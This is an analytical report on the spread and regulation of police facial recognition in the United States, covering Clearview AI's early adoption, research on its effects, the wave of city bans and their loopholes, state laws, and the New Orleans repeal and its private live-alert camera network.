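In early 2020 someone gave BuzzFeed News a copy of Clearview's internal records. The news site's first report, that February, described 2,228 police agencies, companies and other institutions in 27 countries that had run a total of nearly 500,000 searches. In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published a searchable list of 1,803 American public agencies, where more than 7,000 individual users had run nearly 340,000 searches between 2018 and February 2020. The list covers every state except Vermont and includes federal agencies, universities and two high schools.

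That averages about four users per agency and fewer than 50 searches per user, but use was very uneven. New York City police ran more than 11,000 searches and the Illinois secretary of state's office nearly 8,900. Those two and eight other heavy users that BuzzFeed News named ran about 70,000 searches, a fifth of the total.

The reporters contacted every agency. Biometric Update's *Thousands of face biometrics searches without oversight enabled by Clearview market strategy* gives the replies as first published: 335 agencies confirmed that employees had used Clearview, 210 denied it and 1,161 did not answer. BuzzFeed News later revised the first figure to 337 and the last to 1,159. The denials are weak evidence, because another 69 agencies first denied any use, then checked and found that it had happened. In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers couldn't sign up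 on their own, then learned that several had. The sheriff's office in Bergen County, New Jersey, denied using the app, although the logs list more than 7,800 searches under its name.

A listing means only that someone with an account linked to the agency ran at least one search. BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* reports that some searches were tests unrelated to any investigation, and that the data contained misspelled names and agencies in the wrong state. The reporters corrected or removed these errors where they could. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data. Officials at 34 public bodies said that employees had used the app without approval, so an unknown but sizable share of the 1,803 listed agencies had not adopted it.

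Federal agencies also did not know which facial recognition systems their employees used. GAO (2021), the federal government's auditor, found, for example, that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had no way to track which outside systems its employees used between April 2018 and March 2020.

The logs still give a rough upper limit on the early spread. The United States has about 18,000 state and local law enforcement agencies. Even if all 1,803 on the list were among them, a free app with no approval step had reached only about a tenth, far short of "almost every city". But the free offer had been running at full scale for less than a year when the data end, and many officers must not have heard of it. A tenth after so short a time fits the contagion model, and it also fits the threshold model if that model allows for officers who didn't know about the app. What happened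 when the trials ended is better evidence for choosing between the two.

### From trials to contracts

Nobody outside Clearview knows how many trials became contracts. BuzzFeed News reported only that most of the organizations in the logs were on free trials, and that most of the paying customers were local and state police. The company's own totals don't answer the question either. In March 2021 its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that 3,100 law enforcement agencies had used the app. A year later, Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images* gave the same figure for the company's American police "clients".

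Accounts from individual departments explain their choices better than the totals. A police captain in Senoia, a small town near Atlanta, Georgia, moved from a trial to a paid license and had identified one suspect with it, a man accused of cashing fake checks. Fort Wayne, Indiana, paid $4,000 for a year. Its police used the software to identify people at a widely photographed protest in May 2020, but other searches rarely returned a match because the pictures were too poor. The department was reconsidering the contract.

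Other agencies tried the app but did not go on to buy it. Leawood's two users ran 50 searches before the department decided against buying. Police in Texarkana, Texas, stopped using the app after a few months and more than 280 searches, citing reliability and privacy. An officer in Tacoma, Washington, ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial and knew of no arrests that came from them. The sheriff of Montgomery County, Ohio, did not object to two detectives testing the app but declined to adopt it because of unanswered questions about privacy. Utah's public safety department turned it down because the department could not verify where the photographs came from and because residents objected. The state legislature then barred state agencies from accepting free trials of this kind.

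None of these agencies gave price as its reason. Oliver and Kugler heard the opposite, possibly because their respondents had mostly never used facial recognition and may have assumed it was expensive, while the departments in the logs had tried it and knew what it did for them. The reporters were also asking about a company in the news for violating privacy, which probably made privacy a more natural answer than the budget.

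In terms of the threshold model, the trials suggest that many small departments got almost no benefit from the product, because few of their cases produced a clear photograph of an unknown suspect. A price cut can do little to make such a department adopt it. In other places, such as Utah, officials objected to the product itself. The logs don't show which of these reasons led each department to lose interest.

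### Clearview in 2026

Clearview's business with American government grew after the scandal. Ton-That reported one million searches by March 2023, and Biometric Update reported about twice as many a year later. The company's gallery has grown from three billion images to more than 70 billion. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020 and another in September 2025 worth up to $9.2 million.

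Agencies now adopt Clearview's app more formally. Customs and Border Protection employees had run almost 7,500 searches by February 2020 without a contract. According to Biometric Update, the agency's 2026 contract requires Clearview to report each user's name, logins and number of searches every month. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) has published a privacy assessment of the app's use by Bureau of Indian Affairs police. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* also lists two city examples. Dallas police planned in December 2025 to extend their searches to minor crimes such as trespassing and package theft, and the council in Lawton, Oklahoma, approved a policy on facial recognition in spring 2026.

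Wrongful arrests have also continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists at least nine documented American cases across all vendors as of March 2026. That month, news organizations reported that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had relied on a Clearview match to arrest a Tennessee woman for bank fraud, although records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

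American law has restricted whom Clearview can sell to more than it has restricted the company's collection of photographs. In May 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in Illinois by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private businesses anywhere in the country, but it kept its government customers. The settlement of a separate class action would have given the people in the photographs a 23 percent stake in the company, but a federal appeals court threw it out in July 2026 and sent the case back. Vermont's attorney general is also suing.

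Regulators outside the United States acted against Clearview's collection of photographs. More than 30 Canadian law enforcement agencies had access by February 2020, and Toronto's police had run more than 3,400 searches on free trials. Clearview left Canada that July, while privacy commissioners were investigating it. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Britain and elsewhere have since fined it or ordered it to delete data, and it no longer serves the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Police in Toronto and Chicago had started with the same product at about the same time, so cost doesn't explain why only Chicago's police could go on buying it.

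### What police got from face searches

Facial recognition gives police leads. Miami's police department ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions, according to Biometric Update's account of a Washington Post investigation. That is about one arrest for every 13 searches, though detectives might have made some of those arrests without the technology.

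Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared 1,136 American cities in 2016. To account for differences between departments with and without the technology, they combined a model of each department's chance of having facial recognition, based on its measured characteristics, with a model of arrest rates. This "doubly robust" method gives a sound estimate if either of the two models is right. Where police used facial recognition, arrest rates were higher for Black people and lower for white people, which widened the gap between them. Most of the difference came from arrests of adults.

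A later study followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Its abstract appears in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), a notice from Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime prevention organization. The study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in crime in cities that adopted facial recognition with the change over the same years in cities that had not. Felony violence and homicide fell in the adopting cities, and racial disparity in arrests for violent offenses did not grow. Cities that adopted earlier saw larger reductions.

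Both results can be true. The first study covers arrests in general, and the second covers arrests for violent offenses, which are a small part of the total. Police could be using face searches mostly in theft and fraud cases, where a disparity would appear in the first study but not in the second.

The 268-city study has the stronger design because it follows the same cities over time, which cancels out lasting differences between them, such as a long history of heavier street enforcement. That history could lead a department both to arrest more Black residents and to buy facial recognition, which would confound a comparison based on a single year's data. But a department that gets facial recognition may also get cameras, plate readers or more detectives in the same year, and the method would attribute their effects to the software. The large gains among early adopters are also a little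 suspicious, since the software of the 2000s was much worse than today's. The researchers take these gains as a sign that the benefits grow with time. But when effects grow, the standard form of this regression can give misleading averages, because it uses cities that already have the technology as a comparison for later adopters.

Thaddeus Johnson and Natasha Johnson worked on both studies, and their public position has changed. In Scientific American they wrote that there was no solid evidence that facial recognition improves crime control. In a later op-ed they wrote that it saves lives if police use it responsibly.

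Two student theses found less evidence that facial recognition affects crime. Taliaferro (2025), in *Facing the Facts*, compared crime before and after eight Massachusetts municipalities banned the technology between 2019 and 2021. Most crimes showed no significant change, though property damage rose and motor vehicle theft fell. This comparison can only measure the value of searches that police were running and then stopped, and a study of eight small bans might miss a moderate effect. Gao, who used Milwaukee as the comparison city, found no link between the technology and homicide, robbery, assault or theft.

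All of this research came after the trials, so a police chief deciding in 2020 whether to pay $4,000 a year had no study of crime rates to consult and could look only at the results of searches that officers had already run.

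## The American city bans of 2019 to 2021 and what followed

In 2019, while American police officers were signing up for Clearview's free trials, city councils began to ban their own governments from using facial recognition. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted first, on May 14. More than 20 other local governments had followed by the end of 2021, over half of them in Massachusetts or California.

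### San Francisco's vote and the ones after it

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed its ban by 8 votes to 1, the Associated Press reported in *San Francisco bans use of facial recognition technology by police* (2019). The ban was part of a wider law that requires city departments to describe the surveillance tools they use or want, and to get the board's approval for them. It applied to city departments but not to businesses, residents or federal agencies. Catherine Stefani, the only supervisor to vote against it, thought it could compromise public safety. A residents' group, Stop Crime SF, wanted a moratorium instead. Its president told ABA Journal (*As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous*) that a permanent ban would rule out future uses such as finding a kidnap victim.

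When San Francisco's supervisors voted for the ban, they did not know what face recognition software their police had. The department had bought a system with face recognition in 2010 that could search at least half a million mug shots, according to the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. It ran a trial from 2013 to 2017 and no longer used the technology by the time of the vote, TechRadar reported in *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. After the vote, Wired found that the police had also acquired mug shot search software from DataWorks Plus, which neither the public nor the ban's sponsor, Aaron Peskin, had heard of. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) summarizes Wired's findings. A DataWorks executive said the police asked the company to disable the software at about the time city staff were listing what they owned. Police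 documents suggest that the department dismantled the servers after a 90-day trial that ended in January 2019.

City staff also found that the ban had outlawed their own iPhones, which can unlock by recognizing the owner's face. In December 2019 the board amended the ordinance to let departments buy such devices if the devices were "critically necessary" and there was no alternative.

The table lists the bans in order, with dates mainly from Vice's *Facial recognition is racist. Why aren't more cities banning it?* and Taliaferro's thesis. "State searches" are searches of driver's license photographs that the Massachusetts transportation department runs for police on request. A dash marks a missing detail.

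| Date | Place | Who may not use it | Vote | Police use before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco | City departments | 8–1 | Trials, and a search system that police later disabled |
| June 2019 | Somerville, Massachusetts | City government | – | Officers had requested state searches |
| July 2019 | Oakland, California | City government | – | – |
| By December 2019 | Berkeley, California | City government | – | – |
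| December 2019 | Alameda, California | City government | – | Officers were using Clearview trials |
| December 2019 | Brookline and Northampton, Massachusetts | Local government | – | State searches on record for Brookline only |
| January and February 2020 | Cambridge and Springfield, Massachusetts | City government | – | State searches on record for Cambridge only |
| June 2020 | Boston | City government | 13–0 | The city denied any, but detectives had requested state searches |
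| July 2020 | Easthampton, Massachusetts | City government | – | No state searches on record |
| August 2020 | Portland, Maine, and Jackson, Mississippi | City government in Portland, police in Jackson | – | – |
| September 2020 | Portland, Oregon | City government, and businesses open to the public | Unanimous | – |
| September 2020 | Pittsburgh | City government, except through other agencies' systems | – | – |
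| December 2020 | Madison, Wisconsin | City government, with large exceptions for police | – | – |
| December 2020 | New Orleans | City government | – | Police were using it after denying that they did |
| February 2021 | Minneapolis | City government | Unanimous | Campaigners suspected it |
| June 2021 | King County, Washington | County government | – | – |
| December 2021 | Worcester, Massachusetts | City government | – | No state searches on record |
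| April 2023 | Anchorage, Alaska | City agencies | 10–1 | – |

All 13 members of Boston's council voted for the ban, according to Gizmodo's *Boston bans police forces from using facial recognition* (2020). The city said at the time that it did not use the technology (Boston City Council, *City Council votes to ban the use of face surveillance*). The state's records contradict that if "use" includes asking someone else to search. Boston's police also had video analysis software called BriefCam, and a newer version of it could analyze faces. They told the council that they would not sign up for that feature (Connecticut Public, 2020).

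Portland, Oregon, went furthest. Its council unanimously passed two ordinances on September 9, 2020, despite business lobbying. The first applied to city bureaus immediately, and the second barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public from January 1, 2021, according to the City of Portland. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exceptions to the second ordinance for airlines, banks, hotels, shops and concert venues, and Amazon lobbied the city for the first time. The Markup put Amazon's spending at $12,000, while Fight for the Future's *Portland Enacts Strongest Facial Recognition Bans in US* (2020) put it at $24,000.

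The usual count, from Biometric Update, is roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. The table lists 17 places up to December 2020, and adding Santa Cruz, California, which is on EFF's list of bans, would make 18. Four of the five places in 2021 were probably Minneapolis, King County, Worcester and Baltimore, although Baltimore's moratorium exempted the police.

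The count of zero bans for 2023 is wrong. Anchorage's assembly voted in April 2023 to forbid city agencies to use, buy or access facial recognition, as Biometric Update itself reported in *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. Anchorage exempted police investigations that involve several agencies, but Pittsburgh made a similar exception and appears on lists of bans. The later article most likely missed Anchorage. The corrected count is none in 2022 and at least one in 2023.

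The correction barely changes the trend. Local governments passed nearly one ban a month from May 2019 to the end of 2020, one every two or three months in 2021, and one in the following two years.

### What the banning cities had in common

Many of the cities were already arguing about police surveillance in general. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville all passed their bans as part of broader surveillance rules, according to ABA Journal. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, helped draft surveillance ordinances for Oakland, Berkeley, Davis, Palo Alto, Santa Clara and the Bay Area's regional rail system, Golden Gate Xpress reported.

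Campaigners then turned the early laws into a template. ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* includes a model ordinance with blanks for the city's name. The model makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or information obtained from it. A department that receives a search result it did not ask for must log the receipt and report it to the council within seven days. Anyone may sue the city over a violation, and courts may not admit evidence obtained through one. The model's definition of the technology is almost word for word the one in Boston's ordinance, which EFF says many other cities followed.

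Shared drafts and organizers help explain the clusters of bans. Eight of the 351 municipalities in Massachusetts passed bans, a rate that would mean more than 400 bans across the country's roughly 19,500 municipalities. The ACLU of Massachusetts was campaigning for a statewide moratorium at the time, so each local ban there also put pressure on the legislature. But most of the cities that passed bans vote heavily Democratic and several are university towns, so they might have passed similar laws without copying each other.

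Nine places had already banned facial recognition when a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25, 2020, so the protests that followed cannot have started the wave of bans, although accounts of the bans often mention them. Boston's ordinance was also already before the council, which sent it to committee on May 6, according to Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020). All nine of the earlier bans were in California or Massachusetts, while most of the later ones were elsewhere.

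Minneapolis is the clearest case of a ban that the protests over George Floyd's killing helped to pass. A coalition there had been working on a general surveillance ordinance, and after the killing it narrowed its aim to facial recognition, which many people feared police were using to identify protesters. Munira Mohammed of the ACLU of Minnesota told Vice that the average middle-aged white resident would otherwise have been harder to persuade.

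Bans also followed revelations about police use of the technology. Police in New Orleans told activists for months that they did not use it, and the council voted for a ban after it emerged that they did. Boston's vote came as the ACLU disclosed that police in Michigan had wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a false match, according to ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020).

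No statistical study of which cities passed bans appears to exist. An event history analysis like Berry and Berry's study of state lotteries would need predictors for neighboring bans, existing surveillance rules, local campaigns, voting patterns and police use. A common rule of thumb is about ten events per predictor, so about two dozen bans would support only two predictors, too few to separate the effects of all five.

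National opinion does not explain the lopsided votes. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, which Taliaferro cites, 46 percent of American adults thought police use of facial recognition was a good idea for society and 27 percent thought it was a bad one. Councils voted to ban it almost unanimously, which suggests either that their voters differed from the country as a whole or that organized campaigners mattered more than average opinion. The votes also suggest that these cities gave up little by banning it. New York and Detroit, which run their own systems, have not banned police use. Most of the cities in the table had at most searched through another agency's system or tried a product.

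That pattern makes it harder to compare cost and politics as explanations for adoption. If the cities that banned facial recognition were mostly ones whose police would have gained little from it, the threshold model would predict low adoption there even without a ban. Falling prices may also have encouraged bans. Ben Ewen-Campen, who proposed Somerville's ordinance, argued that companies were already marketing the software to police who used it without transparency or regulation, according to MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in*.

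Organizers who spoke to Vice in 2021 gave several reasons for the slowdown. Police lobbies are powerful in state legislatures, which pushes opponents of facial recognition toward smaller victories in cities. Without a tragedy or proof of local harm, interest fades. Some councilors also overestimated the technology, including one in New Orleans who hoped it would stop illegal trash dumping. It is also possible that the cities most willing to pass a ban had already done so.

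### How far the bans bound the police

Six of the 17 bans that The Markup examined, those in Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda, Madison, Northampton and Easthampton, might still let police get facial recognition results from someone else. Pittsburgh's ordinance does not cover systems that another government runs. Councilor Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest and told his colleagues that it "does not stop facial recognition." In Alameda, an assistant city manager testified that the city could benefit from the FBI's software during a crime spree, as long as the city did not pay for it or seek it directly.

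Police in other cities interpreted their bans differently. Madison's police said they could use facial recognition results from businesses, while Easthampton's police accepted results from other police agencies but not from businesses. Northampton's police chief said results from either source were allowed. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, disagreed with the chief because Northampton's law forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time.

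Boston's ban shows how much the wording of an ordinance matters. EFF, which suggested changes to the draft, says the council closed a loophole that might have let police ask third parties to run searches for them. Yet an aide to Michelle Wu, the councilor who wrote the ban, confirmed to The Markup that police might still have access through other agencies. These statements can both be true if officers are barred from asking for a search but allowed to use results they didn't request.

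A 2020 case tested whether San Francisco's ban covered the results of searches run by other agencies. The city's police sent out a bulletin seeking a man suspected of firing a gun, and an intelligence center that serves several governments in the region responded with an unrequested facial recognition search. The center's director, Mike Sena, said that it searches whenever it gets an identification request and that San Francisco's ban does not apply to it. The police said that several officers had already recognized the man. City officials objected that the ban covered the result as well, and the department then said it would no longer be able to use such identifications.

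Enforcement varies just as much. According to EFF, Oakland lets anyone sue over a violation, Minneapolis excludes evidence from illegal searches, Berkeley protects whistleblowers and Brookline disciplines employees who break the rule. These measures help only if someone notices a violation, and Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts pointed out that police have trouble tracing where their tips come from.

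The evidence on compliance consists of police statements and a few criminal cases, so nobody knows how many searches the bans prevented. The bans most clearly restricted police from adopting their own systems. A ban with a loophole may have changed very little for a small department that had always relied on another agency's free searches.

### Crime in Massachusetts after the bans

The main test in Taliaferro's thesis uses the same difference-in-differences method as the 268-city study. It compares the eight Massachusetts municipalities that passed bans with the rest of a sample of 293 municipalities, from 2017 to 2023.

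Property damage rose by about 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 residents, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 9.2. Of the thesis's 12 crime measures, it was the only one with a significant change even at the loose 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 12 tests. When Taliaferro used a newer method that better handles bans passed at different times, the rise was no longer significant. Robbery fell significantly in the monthly data, and simple assault rose significantly in the yearly data, with no consistent pattern.

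A second test compared crime just before and just after the bans in 14 cities. Motor vehicle theft fell in the comparisons of one and two days on either side of a ban, but a council vote is very unlikely to deter car thieves that quickly. Over 14 or 30 days, the estimate was a rise that was not significant. The 14 cities also include Baltimore, whose police were exempt, and Seattle, whose police answer to the city rather than to King County.

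The biggest problem is that in many places the ban changed almost nothing. The records of state searches show requests from Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville before their bans, but none from the other four. Police in Northampton and Easthampton said they could still receive results after their bans. The thesis also gives two dates for Springfield's ban, February 2020 and February 2021. The ACLU's statement on Boston's vote in June 2020 already counts Springfield among the cities with a ban, so the later date must be wrong. If the main comparison used it, about a year of Springfield's data from after the ban is counted as coming from before it.

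Taliaferro concludes that police should stop using the technology until there is better evidence for it. The results support the narrower conclusion that no large rise in crime is visible after these bans. They are weak evidence of what would happen if a city such as New York, whose police run their own searches, passed a ban.

### States choose conditions instead

As city bans became rare, states kept passing laws, but most of these let police keep using facial recognition under conditions. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counts one state with a limit on police use in 2017, 12 in 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. Two states had briefly gone further. Vermont barred police use in October 2020 unless the legislature allowed it, and Virginia passed a similar law in 2021 that legislators have since loosened. The Virginia bill's sponsor, Lashrecse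 Aird, had first proposed only to require local governments' approval for police use, and made the bill stricter after finding support for a ban in the state senate.

| Rule for police | States with the rule at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Get a warrant or court order, or show probable cause | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Search only for serious crimes | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
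| Tell defendants about the search | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| Use software that meets testing or accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia |
| Never arrest on a match alone | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
| Never use it with body cameras | New Hampshire, Oregon |

Minnesota, the fifteenth state, has a narrower restriction. New Jersey's rule comes from a 2023 court decision that defendants have a right to know about the facial recognition search.

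Laperruque favors warrants because they would block searches of protesters without hindering ordinary detective work. Police mostly search for people recorded on camera committing a crime, and that image already gives them probable cause. If so, a warrant rule adds some paperwork to each search but keeps most of the benefit. A state with such a rule should therefore have nearly as many agencies with facial recognition as a state without one, though its officers may search less often.

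Massachusetts shows how a state can undercut stricter city rules. Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign a statewide restriction in late 2020 until legislators added exceptions. The resulting law permits the state searches that officers in Boston and Cambridge had been requesting.

Lawsuits can also limit how police use the technology. Robert Williams and the ACLU settled with Detroit in 2024. The city kept its system, but its police may no longer put someone in a photo lineup based on a match alone. They must also train users and tell defendants about facial recognition searches.

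California's moratorium on using facial recognition with police body cameras expired in January 2023, and legislators have not replaced it. Phil Ting, who had co-sponsored the moratorium, proposed a bill that would permit the technology with conditions. The ACLU, Ting's former ally, supported a rival bill to ban its use with body cameras until 2034.

### Syracuse and Milwaukee in 2026

The newest city law comes from Syracuse, New York, where the council voted unanimously in May 2026 to ban facial recognition and other biometric surveillance in most businesses, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2026), a New York campaign group. In January the news site Gothamist had reported that the supermarket chain Wegmans was using biometric surveillance in its New York City stores. Like Portland's second ordinance, the Syracuse law restricts businesses, so it does not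 belong in a count of police bans. After the vote S.T.O.P. renewed its call for New York City to pass a similar ban.

Milwaukee offers the best recent test of whether a police department will adopt facial recognition when it costs no money. The company Biometrica had offered the police two free software licenses in exchange for about 2.5 million booking photographs. In April 2025 the police presented the idea to the Fire and Police Commission, the city's civilian oversight board, and admitted that for two to three years they had been asking other agencies to run searches for them. According to *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026), eleven members of the city council then wrote to the police chief to oppose the technology, and the city's Equal Rights Commission voted unanimously against it.

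Milwaukee police did not track their facial recognition searches, so the ACLU of Wisconsin had to reconstruct them. Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reports that a search of city email for "facial recognition" found 196,688 messages from 2020 to 2025. The ACLU eventually learned of 18 investigations that had used other agencies' systems. It also reviewed 16 cases that the police had cited to show the technology's value, and in a handful of them the police reports never mentioned facial recognition.

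On February 5, 2026, residents testified for hours before the commission. Many feared that federal agencies would get the data. Immigration agents were then using facial recognition during mass arrests in neighboring Minnesota. Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether the searches were continuing, and a police inspector said they were. The next day the chief, Jeffrey Norman, forbade all members of the department to use facial recognition and dropped the purchase. The police union objected. The county sheriff, who had signed a letter of intent with Biometrica, also withdrew.

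Norman, a police chief, ordered a moratorium, though headlines called it a ban. It lasts until the department finishes a policy on facial recognition, and Norman has suggested that police will almost inevitably use the technology one day.

The commission had no formal power to make Norman do this, because a state law had taken away its authority over police policy. But the department still needed the city's goodwill. Jannene (2026) reported in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that the commission and the council were both ready to step in if the police did not stop. The threat of a vote was enough, so a count of formal veto points would have missed this pressure. Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that the department still wasn't using facial recognition in September 2026, although cases involving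 its earlier searches were still in the courts.

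## New Orleans, Virginia and San Francisco: bans loosened or repealed

New Orleans appears to be the only American city that has repealed a ban on police use of facial recognition. The council then required police to report every search, so there is unusually good data on what happened after the repeal. Virginia replaced its ban after a year with rules for use, and California let its limit on facial recognition in police body cameras expire. In 2024, San Francisco voters gave police more surveillance powers but left the city's ban in place.

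### New Orleans repeals its ban

The New Orleans council passed its ban by 6 votes to 1 on December 17, 2020, a month after the news site The Lens revealed that detectives were requesting face searches from state and federal agencies. Councilman Jason Williams had drafted the ordinance with Eye on Surveillance, a local campaign group. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* reports that the first draft also required approval and regular reports for every surveillance system in the city, but the council removed those parts. The final version banned facial recognition, predictive policing, cell-site simulators and software that tracks people by traits such as clothing. Police could still use a face match if no city official had requested the search or known about it.

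Murders were already rising when the council voted for the ban. Myers, in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*, writes that the ban came when murders had fallen to a multi-decade low, but that low was in 2019, when the city had about 120 murders. It had about 200 in 2020. Homicide reports in the two years to May 2022 were 67 percent higher than in the two years before, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). The city had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, far more per resident than any other American city.

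Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and the NOLA Coalition, a partnership of more than a hundred local businesses and groups, pressed the council to lift the ban. In February 2022 Councilman Eugene Green proposed allowing all four tools again. Green withdrew that version in June and returned with one that kept the bans on predictive policing and trait tracking. The council passed it by 4 votes to 2 on July 21. (The Lens later gave the vote as 5–2, which cannot be right, because one of the seven members was absent.)

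The police still may not run face searches themselves. An investigator may request one only in a case involving a violent crime or a missing person, and only after trying every other way of identifying the suspect. A supervisor then checks that there is reasonable suspicion and sends the image to the state's fusion center in Baton Rouge, where at least two examiners must agree on a match. The rules forbid using the technology for general surveillance.

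Two weeks later the council unanimously passed a second ordinance, written by three opponents of the repeal, that required regular reports on every request. The first draft also required a judge's approval for each search, but the council dropped that requirement after the judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

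Rising crime gave the mayor and the police their main argument, but the repeal also depended on turnover in the council, where five of the seven seats had changed hands since the ban passed. Three of the new members (Green, Freddie King and Oliver Thomas) voted for repeal, and the other two (JP Morrell and Lesli Harris) voted against it. Joe Giarrusso, who had been on the council that passed the ban, cast the deciding vote in the 4–2 result. If he had opposed the repeal, the vote would have tied 3–3. Helena Moreno opposed the repeal but was absent, and her vote would only have made the result 4–3.

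Some officials changed their views after moving to new jobs. Williams, who had helped write the ban, was district attorney by 2022 and told the council that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool."

Price can't explain the repeal, since the city's police relied on other agencies' searches both before and after the ban. Accuracy played only a small part in the debate. Sergeant David Barnes told the council about a suspected serial rapist whose image the police had. According to Campus Safety's *Rising Murder Rate Prompts Reversal, Revision of Facial Recognition Bans* (2022), detectives identified the man from DNA much later, after another abduction and rape. But when Harris questioned him, Barnes had no figures on how often the police had used facial recognition before the ban or what came of it. The best-documented lobbying came from the mayor's office and local businesses, not vendors.

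### Few searches and one arrest

The reports to the council show that the police hardly used the power they had asked for. Jeff Asher's firm AH Datalytics, the council's consultant, analyzed the first nine months, and Verite News published the results in *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). Ng's Politico article *‘Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist’* (2023) analyzed nearly a year of the same records. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* quotes the findings of a federal audit covering 2023. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) covers the longest period. A dash marks a missing figure.

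| Period | Requests | Searches run | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to July 1, 2023 | 15 | 13 | 5 possible matches, no arrests | Verite News |
| October 2022 to about September 2023 | 19 | 15 | 6 possible matches, 3 of them wrong; 1 arrest | Ng |
| 2023 | 19 | – | 1 match that helped investigators | ASIS International |
| October 2022 to May 2025 | – | – | 1 case that led to an arrest | The Washington Post |

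Part of the reason is that a rule requires detectives to try everything else first, so they use facial recognition on the hardest cases. The first search, on October 21, 2022, failed because the photograph was of too poor quality. Investigators told the federal auditors that they were reluctant to ask again because results came slowly and rarely included a match.

New York's police made 9,850 requests in 2019 and got 2,510 possible matches, a rate of 25 percent. New Orleans did no worse, with possible matches in 6 of 15 searches, or 40 percent. But 15 searches are too few for a firm comparison, and New York did not disclose how many of its matches were wrong. The cities differed more in volume, with New York making more than 20 times as many requests per resident.

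Only one of the 15 searches Ng examined was for a white suspect. Morrell called the program "wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist". The police replied that race played no part in which images they submitted. Ng found no false arrests. In one of the three wrong matches, a homicide case, the man the software picked out had not been in the area.

The poor results did not change the council's position. Morrell said in 2023 that supporters still had a majority and that there was no point in proposing another ban without the votes. Green argued that even one solved crime in ten years would be a victory if nobody abused the system. The council had restored the technology without data on its benefits and kept it after the results were poor, so evidence of usefulness had little influence on either decision.

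### The private camera network

While the approved searches produced one arrest, some New Orleans officers were getting live facial recognition alerts on their phones. The alerts came from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras, mostly on private buildings, about 200 of which can recognize faces. Hosting the simplest cameras costs $20 a month, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*.

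The city pays nothing. Lagarde says he added the live system in 2022, while The Washington Post dates it to early 2023 and reports that an $87,000 bequest paid for some of the cameras. Live facial recognition had become cheap enough for a small charity to run it across a city center, with no city purchase for the council to block.

The software compares passers-by with Lagarde's watch lists. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an NPR report, describes hundreds of alerts on a busy day and lists of about 250 people, some wanted by police agencies and others chosen by Lagarde. When the cameras found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers, who went to look for them.

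In one 2024 case, a detective investigating a phone theft sent Lagarde still images from the city's own cameras. Lagarde searched for the suspect's clothing, found clearer footage of the face, and used facial recognition to suggest a name. The detective matched that name to social media photographs and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later the network's cameras spotted him in the French Quarter, where police arrested him. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition.

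Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its live system had played a role in at least 34 arrests by May 2025. That would be far more arrests than the approved searches produced, but nobody can check the number. Barnes said Lagarde sometimes overstated the technology's role. The police reported none of these cases to the council. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, although the ordinance limits searches to violent crimes and missing people.

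Whether officers broke the law depends on whether receiving an alert counts as using the technology. Williams compared Lagarde to a neighbor who looks out of the window and calls the police. The comparison fits unsolicited alerts, but not the phone case, in which a detective asked for help. A forecast based on official adoptions would count New Orleans's retrospective search through the state but miss live facial recognition, which officers used more but no one with authority had formally approved.

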